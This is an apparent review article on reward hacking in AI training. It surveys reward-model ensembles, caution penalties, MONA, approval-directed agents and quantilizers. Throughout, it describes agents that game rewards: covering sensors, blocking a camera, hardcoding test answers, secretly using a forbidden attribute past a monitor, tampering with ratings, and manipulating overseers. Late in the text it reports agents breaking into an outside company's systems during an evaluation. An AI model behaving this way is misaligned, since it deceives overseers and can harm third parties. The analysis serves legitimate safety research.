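Response A has the highest mean score, but both pessimistic rules reject it because one model scores it very low. The worst-case rule selects B, which all the models score the same. The penalised rule selects C, because its mean is higher than B's by more than the penalty for the models' slight disagreement.

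If all three models gave a fourth response a score of 9, it would win under every rule, however bad it was. The worst-case rule protects against an overrated response only if at least one model in the ensemble does not overrate it.

Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, one model's scores for a prompt could all be 10 points lower than the others'. The minimum would then always be that model's score, and the other models would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

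### The first ensemble studies

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models on comparisons labelled by a gold model. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 responses from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

At N = 12,500, all three ways of combining scores improved the gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Averaging alone therefore gave a good part of the gain. Pessimism made a difference with noisy labels, where the mean score led to over-optimisation and the two pessimistic scores did not. Using a smaller N with a single model would also have recovered some of the improvement, since the single models' gold scores peaked before 12,500 responses.

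Coste and colleagues also trained the language model by reinforcement learning. Pessimism reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent over-optimisation, and performance suffered considerably. In this experiment, pessimism with a small KL penalty clearly did better than a KL penalty alone.

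Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. For each of three tasks, two in summarisation and one in dialogue, they trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes by pretraining five copies of a language model and fine-tuning each copy five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on the dialogue task and on one of the summarisation tasks.

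Models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors, so when one overrated a response, the others tended to overrate it too. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning, which takes less compute because every member starts from the same pretrained model.

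Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long reply that failed to address the user's request. Summaries became too short when optimised for factual accuracy and too long when optimised for quality, and an assistant optimised for helpfulness overused stock formats. The worst-case score also performed worse than the alternatives.

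The labels may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues added random errors to the labels, which favour no particular kind of response. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements for the dialogue task and one of the summarisation tasks. A consistent human bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can mislead every member of the ensemble.

Later work built ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced over-optimisation with a different family of models, then attached three output layers to one shared network. This ensemble reached about the same gold score as three complete reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small, separate add-on networks resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues'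 finding that members with less in common catch more of each other's errors.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, developed a method that needs only one reward model. They call it caution, because it reverses a technique that rewards agents for exploring unfamiliar situations. It works as follows:

1. The language model answers a set of ordinary prompts.
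2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those answers.
3. The language model writes N answers to a new prompt, and the predictor's error on each one measures how unfamiliar it is.
4. The developer selects the answer with the highest value of reward − λ × error.

They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor learned from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two tests were MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with N running from 1 to 512:

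| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Caution, best N | 82.6 | 12.3 | 18.5 |
| Caution, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity only, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report that caution improved GSM8K accuracy by a relative 4.2 per cent over the reward model's peak. They also report a relative gain of 15.5 per cent over the reward model's final accuracy, which compares caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512.

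Taking fewer samples would have achieved much of this. On GSM8K at N = 512, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model alone. Using the reward model at its best N instead of 512 would have gained 7.8 points. On the other two tests, the reward model at its best N did better than caution at 512. With each method at its best N, caution was ahead by 3.3, 0.8 and 1.2 points, and only the 3.3-point difference is clearly larger than the reported margins of error.

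However, a developer needs a set of problems with known answers to find the best N. Without one, caution is useful because it reduces the accuracy lost to a poor choice of N. With caution, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points between the best N and 512 on GSM8K, but by 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

The last row of the table fits less well with the idea of discounting a partly trusted reward. Here the developer ignored the reward model's score and selected the most familiar answer, and this beat caution on the two harder tests. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model becomes misleading on problems much harder than those it was trained on. In a GSM8K experiment, too, accuracy was highest when the reward model had little influence. At N = 512, accuracy rose from 71.2 per cent with no weight on familiarity to 81.0 with a weight of 0.8, and was still 79.8 with a weight of 1, where the reward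 no longer counted.

Some of the improvement probably reflects formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set form, and familiar answers usually followed it. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score out of 1,000 answers to a long, wrong one that lacked the required last line, and caution moved that answer down to 996th. Yu and colleagues note that many responses to easy problems give the right answer in the wrong form, and that selecting for familiarity filters these out. This does improve test results, but it is not the same as detecting a false reward.

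The measure of doubt also works less well when the predictor is too good. Larger predictors had about half the error of small ones in reproducing the reward model's features, but led to slightly lower accuracy at N = 512. They had learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers too, so their error no longer distinguished those answers from ordinary ones.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified mathematical model. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right about the features of familiar answers and wrong only about other features. Sycophancy would violate this assumption if flattering answers were common in the predictor's training data.

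Two methods from 2025 limit how far the selected answers may depart from the language model's usual ones, instead of lowering individual scores. Yu and colleagues say that a chi-squared version by Audrey Huang, Block and others kept accuracy from falling as N grew but rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They say that a KL version by Hadi Khalaf and others improved little on ordinary best-of-N. Yu and colleagues developed a competing method, but their own figures support the first finding, because they show that a well-chosen N is hard to beat.

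### Discounting rewards when people disagree

Singha tested the discounting of uncertain rewards on grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models, so the results bear on chatbots only indirectly. The agent ranks its actions by

score = mean value / (1 + λ × U)

where the mean value is the average of several estimates of the action's return. U is the average of two standard deviations, one across those estimates and one across the ratings of three simulated annotators. With λ = 2, an action with a mean value of 9 and U = 2 scores 1.8, so it loses to a certain value of 4. The formula works only for positive values. An action with a mean value of −9 and the same U would score −1.8, so doubt would make a bad action look better.

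In the largest grid, traps gave a false reward. Over the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary agent entered them about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. Conservative Q-learning, an established method that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, did no better than the ordinary agent. This is expected, because the traps were familiar by then.

The main attraction of this approach is that annotators can still disagree about an action after it has become familiar. But Singha designed one of the three annotators to give erratic scores at the traps, so the experiment's design ensured disagreement there. In the smallest grid, the ordinary agent made about 16 trap visits per episode. Discounting for annotator disagreement alone reduced this to 9, discounting for model disagreement alone to 4, and using both to about 0.

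An agent could also avoid every trap by never leaving its starting square, so avoiding traps doesn't show that it can do the task. In the smallest grid, the average true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, although reaching the goal gave a reward of 10. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true return fell from 77.6 to 3.2. Under the paper's definition of that gap, however, an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0 make it at least 13.1, which is still a large improvement. The work is a single-author preprint, and a test with real annotators would be more informative than another simulated one.

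### When conservatism comes before the reward model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training made later reward hacking worse. They first trained a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons using Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. By conservatism they mean keeping the model close to a reference policy, rather than lowering doubtful rewards. A DPO setting called β controls how strongly training does this, and is unrelated to the β in Cohen and Hutter's agent.

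The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, at three values of β. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, using the mean score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They recorded the disagreement between the reward models but did not subtract it from the reward, so this second stage was not pessimistic about the reward. The experiment therefore tests whether a cautious starting point protects a model that later maximises an unreliable reward.

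To measure hacking, they divided the average reward-model score and the true accuracy by their starting values and subtracted the second ratio from the first. They then added up this gap over the periods of the run when it was positive. The totals were 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues give no standard errors or results from repeated runs. Their measure is also fragile because it divides by the reward model's starting score. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the same change can look large or small. At the lowest β, the gap reached about minus three million. That could happen if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by roughly one ten-millionth. The gap would be hugely negative whenever the model solved anything,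 and periods with a negative gap add nothing to the total. In that case, the lowest β would appear safest largely because its first accuracy measurement was zero.

The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the model's answers less varied and so easier to steer towards the reward models' errors. The measurements offer little support for this. Before the second stage, the variety of word choices was almost identical at all three settings of β, and the proof in the appendix implies that it should rise with β, not fall. Answers from the high-β model were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but mostly between the two lower settings, whereas measured hacking rose mostly between the two higher ones.

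The second stage had its own penalty for departing from the starting model, and the strength of that penalty also depended on β, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of a different penalty later on. Sahoo and colleagues recommend keeping β below about 1.08, based on a three-parameter curve that passes exactly through their three points. They acknowledge that such a fit is weak evidence and call for tests with more settings and other models. Their result, from one team's workshop paper, justifies running those tests before developers consider weakening offline penalties.

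## How do myopic and approval-based designs avoid reward hacking?

Like ordinary RL, methods that lower doubtful rewards or penalise unusual behaviour give an action credit for later rewards, including false ones that it made possible. Myopic and approval-based designs remove that credit.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea of approval in *Approval directed agents* (2014). If artificial agents pursue their own objectives and are as smart as people, he wrote, their goals may shape the future as much as human goals do. In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, he describes an alternative agent that picks the action a with the highest value of

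V(a) = how good the human operator would judge action a to be, after reflection

A goal-directed agent instead maximises a utility function over outcomes, so its designers have to get that function right for every outcome the agent might bring about. Christiano thought judging actions would be easier, because an operator can correct mistakes as they happen and does not have to evaluate the whole future in advance. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, gives the boat race as an example, since a person judging each action would not have approved of another lap of the lagoon.

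Christiano's definition refers to what the operator would think after reflection. But developers can train an agent only on the ratings that operators actually give, which the agent may be able to influence.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 0.7, or tamper with the rating system. Tampering deserves a rating of 0 but makes the next rating read 1, whatever the operator thinks. If the operator rates each action after the agent takes it, working receives 0.7 and tampering receives 1, so even completely myopic training favours tampering.

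Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change the question that the operator answers. The agent takes one action but asks for a rating of another, which it samples separately. If the agent works half the time and tampers half the time, the average ratings in this example are

- working: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85
- tampering: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

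Tampering now inflates the ratings for working and for tampering equally often, so working still has the higher average rating and training favours it. The difference shrinks as tampering becomes more common, and disappears if the agent always tampers. The method also fails if the agent can tamper in a way that raises only the ratings for tampering.

In their simulations, Uesato and colleagues computed the approval from another trained agent's value estimates. In real tasks, people would have to supply the approval by judging an action's long-term value without seeing how it turns out.

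### How MONA trains an agent

MONA applies approval to tasks with several steps. It differs from ordinary RL in the quantity that training maximises when it adjusts an action:

- ordinary RL: immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards
- myopic optimisation: immediate reward
- MONA: immediate reward + approval

Myopic optimisation is ordinary RL with a discount factor of 0. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

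In the sensor example, a purely myopic agent takes the small gain, because no other first action has an immediate reward. Suppose an overseer thinks that proper preparation will be worth 0.6 later and sees no use in covering the sensor:

| First action | Immediate reward | Approval | MONA total | Ordinary RL total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare properly | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
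| Take the small gain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The MONA agent prepares properly. The overseer does not have to know that a covered sensor gives false readings, because an action that seems pointless gets no approval. The estimate of 0.6 is slightly too low, but any estimate above 0.2 would lead to the same choice, as long as the estimate for covering the sensor was lower.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from many sources, including human scores, a hand-written function, a model trained on human judgements, or another AI system. Because training can happen offline, an overseer could commission a research project to evaluate a single step. The main restriction is that approval must not depend on observing the action's consequences. The agent may explain its action before the overseer rates it, though this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer to give a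 mistaken rating.

A MONA agent can still learn to carry out a plan with any number of steps if the overseer approves of each one.

### What the agent gains by controlling the future

Farquhar and colleagues state this difference as a theorem using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something that training maximises for that action.

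Under ordinary RL, such a path leads to every later reward:

action → current state → next state → … → later state → later reward

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step onwards. Under MONA there are only two paths:

action → current state → immediate reward

action → current state → approval

The action still affects later states and rewards, but training ignores those rewards when it adjusts the action. According to the theorem, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. Covering the sensor still produces a false reading of 1.0 in the second step, but that reading no longer reinforces the decision to cover it.

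The agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so training can reward it for misleading the overseer about its current action. Decoupled approval deals with one version of this problem, in which an action corrupts the rating it receives.

The theorem also does not establish what a trained agent will do. An action that prepares a reward hack might get high approval for some unrelated reason, and a language model might have learned to seek rewards before MONA training began. Farquhar and colleagues argue that finding a long-term hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one through training, since plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by chance. They do not prove this, and they acknowledge that the general case for myopia is hard to make precise.

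### Three experiments

Experiments compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods in each. In the first two environments, the agent was a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each task had two steps.

**Test-driven coding.** In the task with the easy tests, the agent wrote ten tests in the first step and a program to pass them in the second. A separate language model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem well. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers prompted the agent to be a bad programmer, because the model was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.

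The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the coding score. Under ordinary RL, the agent could lose its entire test-writing score and still earn more total reward if the program then passed an extra fifth of the tests. It did not have to lose much, because easy tests can still be correct and score well. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, ordinary RL reached a higher observed reward than MONA but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Agents trained with each method tried writing easy tests during training, but only those trained with ordinary RL learned the strategy.

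Filan asked Lindner why MONA had not also learned to write easy tests, since a rater that checks only correctness should score an easy test as highly as a hard one. Lindner replied that training would at least not push the agent towards easy tests. He also suspected that the rater scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions, much as a person would find it odd to see the same trivial case repeated. The researchers did not test a rater that scored easy and thorough tests equally. With such a rater, MONA's safety would have depended on which tests the model tended to write before training.

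**Loan decisions.** Here the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers labelled each application according to whether income exceeded expenses, flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random, and then assigned nationality to match the label. Nationality therefore predicted the correct label 100 per cent of the time and cash flow 70 per cent of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could be right only about 70 per cent of the time.

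Across five random seeds, MONA scored about as high as an agent can without using nationality. Ordinary RL scored higher while triggering almost no penalty, so it was using the forbidden attribute despite the monitor. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply, and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

They also found that the monitor mattered less than they expected. In one experiment they accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

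In the camera gridworld, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. With a limit of 50 steps, pushing in two boxes earned at least 1.5 in total and pushing in one earned less than 1, so the agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera. The agent trained with MONA learned to push in a single box, although hacking became more likely with a longer optimisation horizon.

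The approval in the gridworld came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. The experiment shows what MONA can do with a very good overseer, but a designer who already had such a policy would have little need to train another.

In a fourth environment, the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach two bidders to take turns at winning auctions cheaply. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating but settled into normal competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Ordinary RL did not learn the expected strategy, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

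### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to give better approval by finding out what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the language model decide on each rewritten application and used the score of that decision as the approval for the first step.

This removed any reason for the agent to coordinate with later decisions, since a separate, fixed model now made them. But the agent could still earn more approval by influencing that model, and it learned to do so. Its decisions again depended on nationality, even though each step's training was myopic.

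The safety of MONA therefore depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if they completed the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes that judgement.
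4. The overseer, or another fixed policy, completes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward.
5. The agent itself completes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent completes the task in reality and the overseer passes the final reward back to the earlier steps.

The main language-model experiments used the second source, and the failed loan experiment used the fourth. The sixth is equivalent to ordinary RL. More generally, if the approval equals ordinary RL's value function, which gives the expected sum of later rewards, then MONA's total is the same as ordinary RL's. In the sensor example, approval would be 0.7 for preparing and 1.0 for covering the sensor, so the agent would cover it. Training would still be myopic, but the agent would learn the reward hack because the overseer's approval already accounts for later rewards.

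### A reproduction with learned approval

A practical overseer is likely to be a trained model, which will make mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's study of the camera gridworld, tests several such overseers.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the Google DeepMind team released, without repeating the full neural-network training. In those data, the ordinary RL agent hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

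The learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers trained on sample runs. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

An agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath makes the same point and notes that the best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

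The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacking. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack, so a harder test would be to train the overseer only on intended behaviour and see whether it still withheld approval when the agent blocked the camera.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, who had worked on decoupled approval, argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety.

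His first complaint is that myopic training makes the overseer's job harder. When an agent sends an email under ordinary RL, the overseer can wait for the reply to show whether the email was any good before giving a reward. Under myopic training, they have to decide at once. Similarly, a program can learn Go from a simple rule about who has won, while an overseer who approved individual moves would need to understand the point of each one.

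He also doubted that myopic training would stop an agent from thinking ahead. If approval depends on an action's long-term effects, an agent can predict the approval better by reasoning about those effects. He showed that for any approval function there is a reward function that makes ordinary RL prefer the same actions:

reward = approval − γ × (highest approval available at the next step)

Here "approval" means the whole score that myopic training uses, which for MONA includes the immediate reward. With γ = 1 in the sensor example, the equivalent first-step rewards are

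- preparing: 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1
- covering the sensor: 0 − 1.0 = −1.0
- taking the small gain: 0.2 − 0 = 0.2

An ordinary RL agent then adds the second-step rewards of 0.7, 1.0 and 0. Its totals are 0.6, 0 and 0.2, the same as under MONA. The penalty of 1.0 for covering the sensor cancels the reward from the false reading that follows.

Shah agreed with the mathematics and accepted that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But he saw no reason to convert approval into a reward, since the agent would then have to work out again what it already knew from the approval. He thought the real advantage of approval was that it makes errors less harmful. A small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, whereas a small mistake in judging single actions is unlikely to do so. Ngo's equivalence assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the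 training process, and he accepted that the two methods may behave very differently if it can.

Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that a MONA agent is unable to think ahead. It may fully understand a hidden strategy, but training gives it no incentive to take the first step unless the overseer sees some value in that step.

Ngo and Shah disagreed most about how people judge actions. Ngo expected an overseer of a highly capable agent to rate each action by imagining its consequences, which brings back most of the problems of rewarding outcomes. Shah thought people often judge actions by habits and rules without working out the consequences. Shah also thought the overseer might be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

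### Seeing the result but not the route

In Ngo's example of what could go wrong, an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book. The imagined propaganda influences the overseer, who approves the paragraph that leads to it. An overseer who could not predict the book in that much detail would be safe from the propaganda, but Ngo doubted that such an overseer could judge complicated work well enough to train a capable agent.

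Filan put this objection to Lindner, who accepted that such a strategy could be the best available even under myopic training. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the example starts with an agent already planning to manipulate its overseer. Filan answered with a deliberately far-fetched story that required no such plan. An AI system makes chemicals and happens to produce a mild toxin that puts people in a good mood. The overseer foresees that they will like it and approves, so the system makes the next batch slightly stronger. Lindner did not dispute the story's logic and said the question was how likely such cases are.

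The general problem, according to Filan, is that an overseer with an intermediate amount of foresight can foresee a good result but not the bad way of reaching it, and so approve of a strange first step. For example, they might correctly predict that an unusual company structure will make large profits without noticing that the profits will come from misconduct. An overseer who foresees nothing will not approve of the strange step, and one who foresees both the result and the way of reaching it will disapprove.

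In the sensor example, the overseer might have a forecasting tool that predicts the sensor's readings but does not explain them. The tool predicts that covering the sensor will produce a reading of 1.0. If the overseer uses this prediction as their approval score, they unintentionally supply ordinary RL's value function.

Lindner thinks this intermediate case is uncommon when a person thinks a plan through, because someone who could predict the result that well would usually see how it came about. He agrees that prediction markets are vulnerable, since a few traders might spot the reward hack and bet on its success without telling anyone why. He also agrees that an overseer could mistakenly approve a second optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, because its stated objective looks right. In each case, he says, the later reward has influenced the approval. MONA's developers have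 no general method for preventing this.

### Hacks within a single step

MONA's weakness against single-step hacks showed up in the coding task, where the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer. Such a program passes every test without solving the problem. The length penalty discouraged this by subtracting 0.002 for every character, or 0.6 for 300 characters. It worked because the researchers knew about the hack and could find a simple feature that identified it.

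Designers can make MONA stricter by choosing shorter steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. For a system much more capable than people, nobody knows how small that would have to be. Shorter steps also require the overseer to make more judgements, each about a smaller part of a plan whose purpose may not yet be clear.

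### Good plans that nobody understands

An overseer who withholds approval from puzzling actions will also reject some excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. MONA would probably not have learned this move, because top players at first took it for a blunder and only later understood how good it was.

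Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this move is a poor example. Lee Sedol thought hard about it when he returned to the board, and the commentators found it unusual but began to see its point. Some of the openings Go programs later discovered fit the argument better, because people could see their value only after playing them out for about ten moves. An overseer who looked that far ahead might have approved of many of them.

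MONA can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much observed reward as the expert. It can earn more because it picks the best available action at every step, even if the expert would not have thought of it. Lindner compares this to supervising students, where he often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have come up with himself.

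It is unknown how far such an agent could surpass its overseer. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a system that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how much better than that amateur it becomes. The true reward in Go is known exactly, so the experiment would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA, with no reward hacking to complicate the result.

### Whether to use MONA on current systems

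In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify a possible loss of performance. They expected developers to be able to detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm, and they recommended better monitoring first.

They make an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. Using the monitor's output as a reward in ordinary RL can make matters worse, because the agent may learn to hide the behaviour instead of avoiding it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

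The premise that current risks are limited looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The failure is hard to call low-stakes because it harmed an outside company.

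The agents might have learned the behaviour from training over many steps, from rewards for single steps, or from their earlier training on text, so the incident does not show that MONA would have prevented it. To find out, developers would have to train similar agents with and without MONA and compare them. MONA's published tests with language models involved only two steps and a much weaker model, so they are little help in estimating how much performance such agents would lose under MONA.

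## How do the designs compare in safety and usefulness?

How much performance a developer gives up by using MONA depends on the alternative. In their June 2025 interview, Filan and Lindner compared MONA with conservative methods, quantilizers and plain optimisation.

### A tentative ranking

Filan suggested that performance rises from conservative methods to MONA, then quantilizers, then plain optimisation. But he added that quantilizers would probably perform at MONA's level for some range of settings.

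Filan thought MONA probably did better than most of the conservative methods, depending on how the overseer forms their approval. He meant designs like Michael Cohen's, which include agents that avoid unusual behaviour because they are used to high rewards, agents that hand over to a person when they expect a low reward, and agents that maximise only over actions that a person has some probability of taking.

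Lindner agreed that MONA could do better. He thought the main problem with conservative methods was making an agent safe without leaving it purely myopic. Approval gives a MONA agent another source of foresight.

He did not accept that quantilizers clearly outperform MONA. Developers can tune either method for more safety or more performance, so he saw neither as better in theory and wanted an experiment to compare them. Filan himself said that quantilizers need stronger assumptions and are harder to set up.

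Filan described a quantilizer as an AI system trained to get, for example, the 90th percentile of the reward it could possibly get, or perhaps to randomise across percentiles. Under Taylor's stricter definition, the percentiles refer to a base distribution of actions, and the agent samples from everything above the cut-off. This difference matters in the sensor example, where the top tenth contains only covering the sensor if the three plans count equally, but is 99 per cent proper preparation if each plan counts in proportion to how often workers follow it.

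### The designs on the two-step example

In that example, preparing properly earns a real reward of 0.7 later, covering the sensor produces a false reading of 1.0, and taking the small gain earns 0.2 immediately. An ordinary RL agent covers the sensor, and a purely myopic agent takes the small gain.

A worst-case agent's choice depends on which rewards it doubts. Suppose that its uncertainty set contains two reward functions, which differ only in whether a covered sensor's reading is genuine. The worst-case totals are

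- preparing: 0.7
- covering the sensor: 0
- taking the small gain: 0.2

so the agent prepares properly. But the designer had to know which reading to doubt, and a designer who knew that could probably have fixed the sensor.

Now suppose the designer has no idea which later readings are false, so the set allows any of them to be worth 0. The worst case for preparing then falls to 0, so the agent takes the small gain and becomes the purely myopic agent that Lindner was worried about.

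Partial trust does not help if it applies equally to every later reward. Suppose the agent assumes that each later reward is really worth a fraction w of its reading. The totals are then

- preparing: 0.7w
- covering the sensor: 1.0w
- taking the small gain: 0.2

The agent covers the sensor when w is above 0.2 and takes the small gain when w is below 0.2. No value of w makes it prepare properly, because 1.0 stays larger than 0.7 when both later rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. A design needs information that distinguishes the two later rewards to select the good plan.

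In MONA, the overseer supplies this information. Suppose they give an approval of 0.6 to preparing, 0.1 to covering the sensor and 0 to the small gain. They might give the cover some approval because they think it keeps dust out. Adding the immediate rewards gives totals of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, so the agent prepares properly despite the overseer's mistake about the cover. A quantilizer instead gets its information from the base distribution, in which workers prepare properly far more often than they cover the sensor.

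| Design | What the agent does | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Covers the sensor | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trust factor w above 0.2 | Covers the sensor | 1.00 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Prepares 99% of the time, otherwise covers | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| MONA | Prepares properly | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Worst case, covered sensor doubted | Prepares properly | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Worst case, all later rewards doubted | Takes the small gain | 0.20 | 0.20 |
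| Trust factor w below 0.2 | Takes the small gain | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Purely myopic training | Takes the small gain | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These results fit Filan's order when ranked by observed reward, although the quantilizer is ahead of MONA by only 0.003 before rounding. Ordinary RL comes last by true reward, so his ranking makes most sense for tasks where the reward is sound. Lindner noted the same difference between observed and true reward in the MONA experiments. The example also shows that a conservative agent can match MONA if its doubts about the reward are specific enough.

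### Good plans that each design misses

Even with a sound reward, each design misses some good plans. Cohen and Hutter's agent tends to avoid unprecedented actions until its mentor has taken them, and a quantilizer rarely finds a plan that people would almost never follow. MONA does not reinforce an action whose value the overseer cannot see, even if the action is common.

The quantilizer's results depend more on the workers' habits than MONA's do. If the workers prepare properly only 0.2 per cent of the time, cover the sensor 0.1 per cent of the time, and otherwise take the small gain, the best setting for a quantilizer becomes q = 0.003. At that setting, it covers the sensor a third of the time, and its expected true reward falls to 0.47. MONA's totals stay the same, although training can reinforce preparing only if the agent sometimes tries it.

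MONA does worse than a quantilizer if workers usually prepare properly out of habit and the overseer cannot see what the preparation achieves. The overseer then gives the preparation no approval, so the MONA agent takes the small gain, while a quantilizer would still prepare.

The theorems do not support ranking MONA above conservative methods in general. Under the right conditions, a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert, but Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar long-run guarantee relative to its mentor. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a one-step improvement on the expert. Cohen and Hutter's agent plans over its whole future, so once its world-models agree, it could find long strategies that MONA would miss. But nobody can run that agent in its general form, so Filan may still be right in practice.

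### Which hacks each design can reach

MONA removes the incentive to set up a reward hack in an earlier step, so it makes no difference to a task with only one step. Lindner pointed out that developers typically train chatbots from human feedback on a single response at a time, which he called a kind of MONA already. Adopting MONA for that training would not correct a reward model that overrates flattery or long answers.

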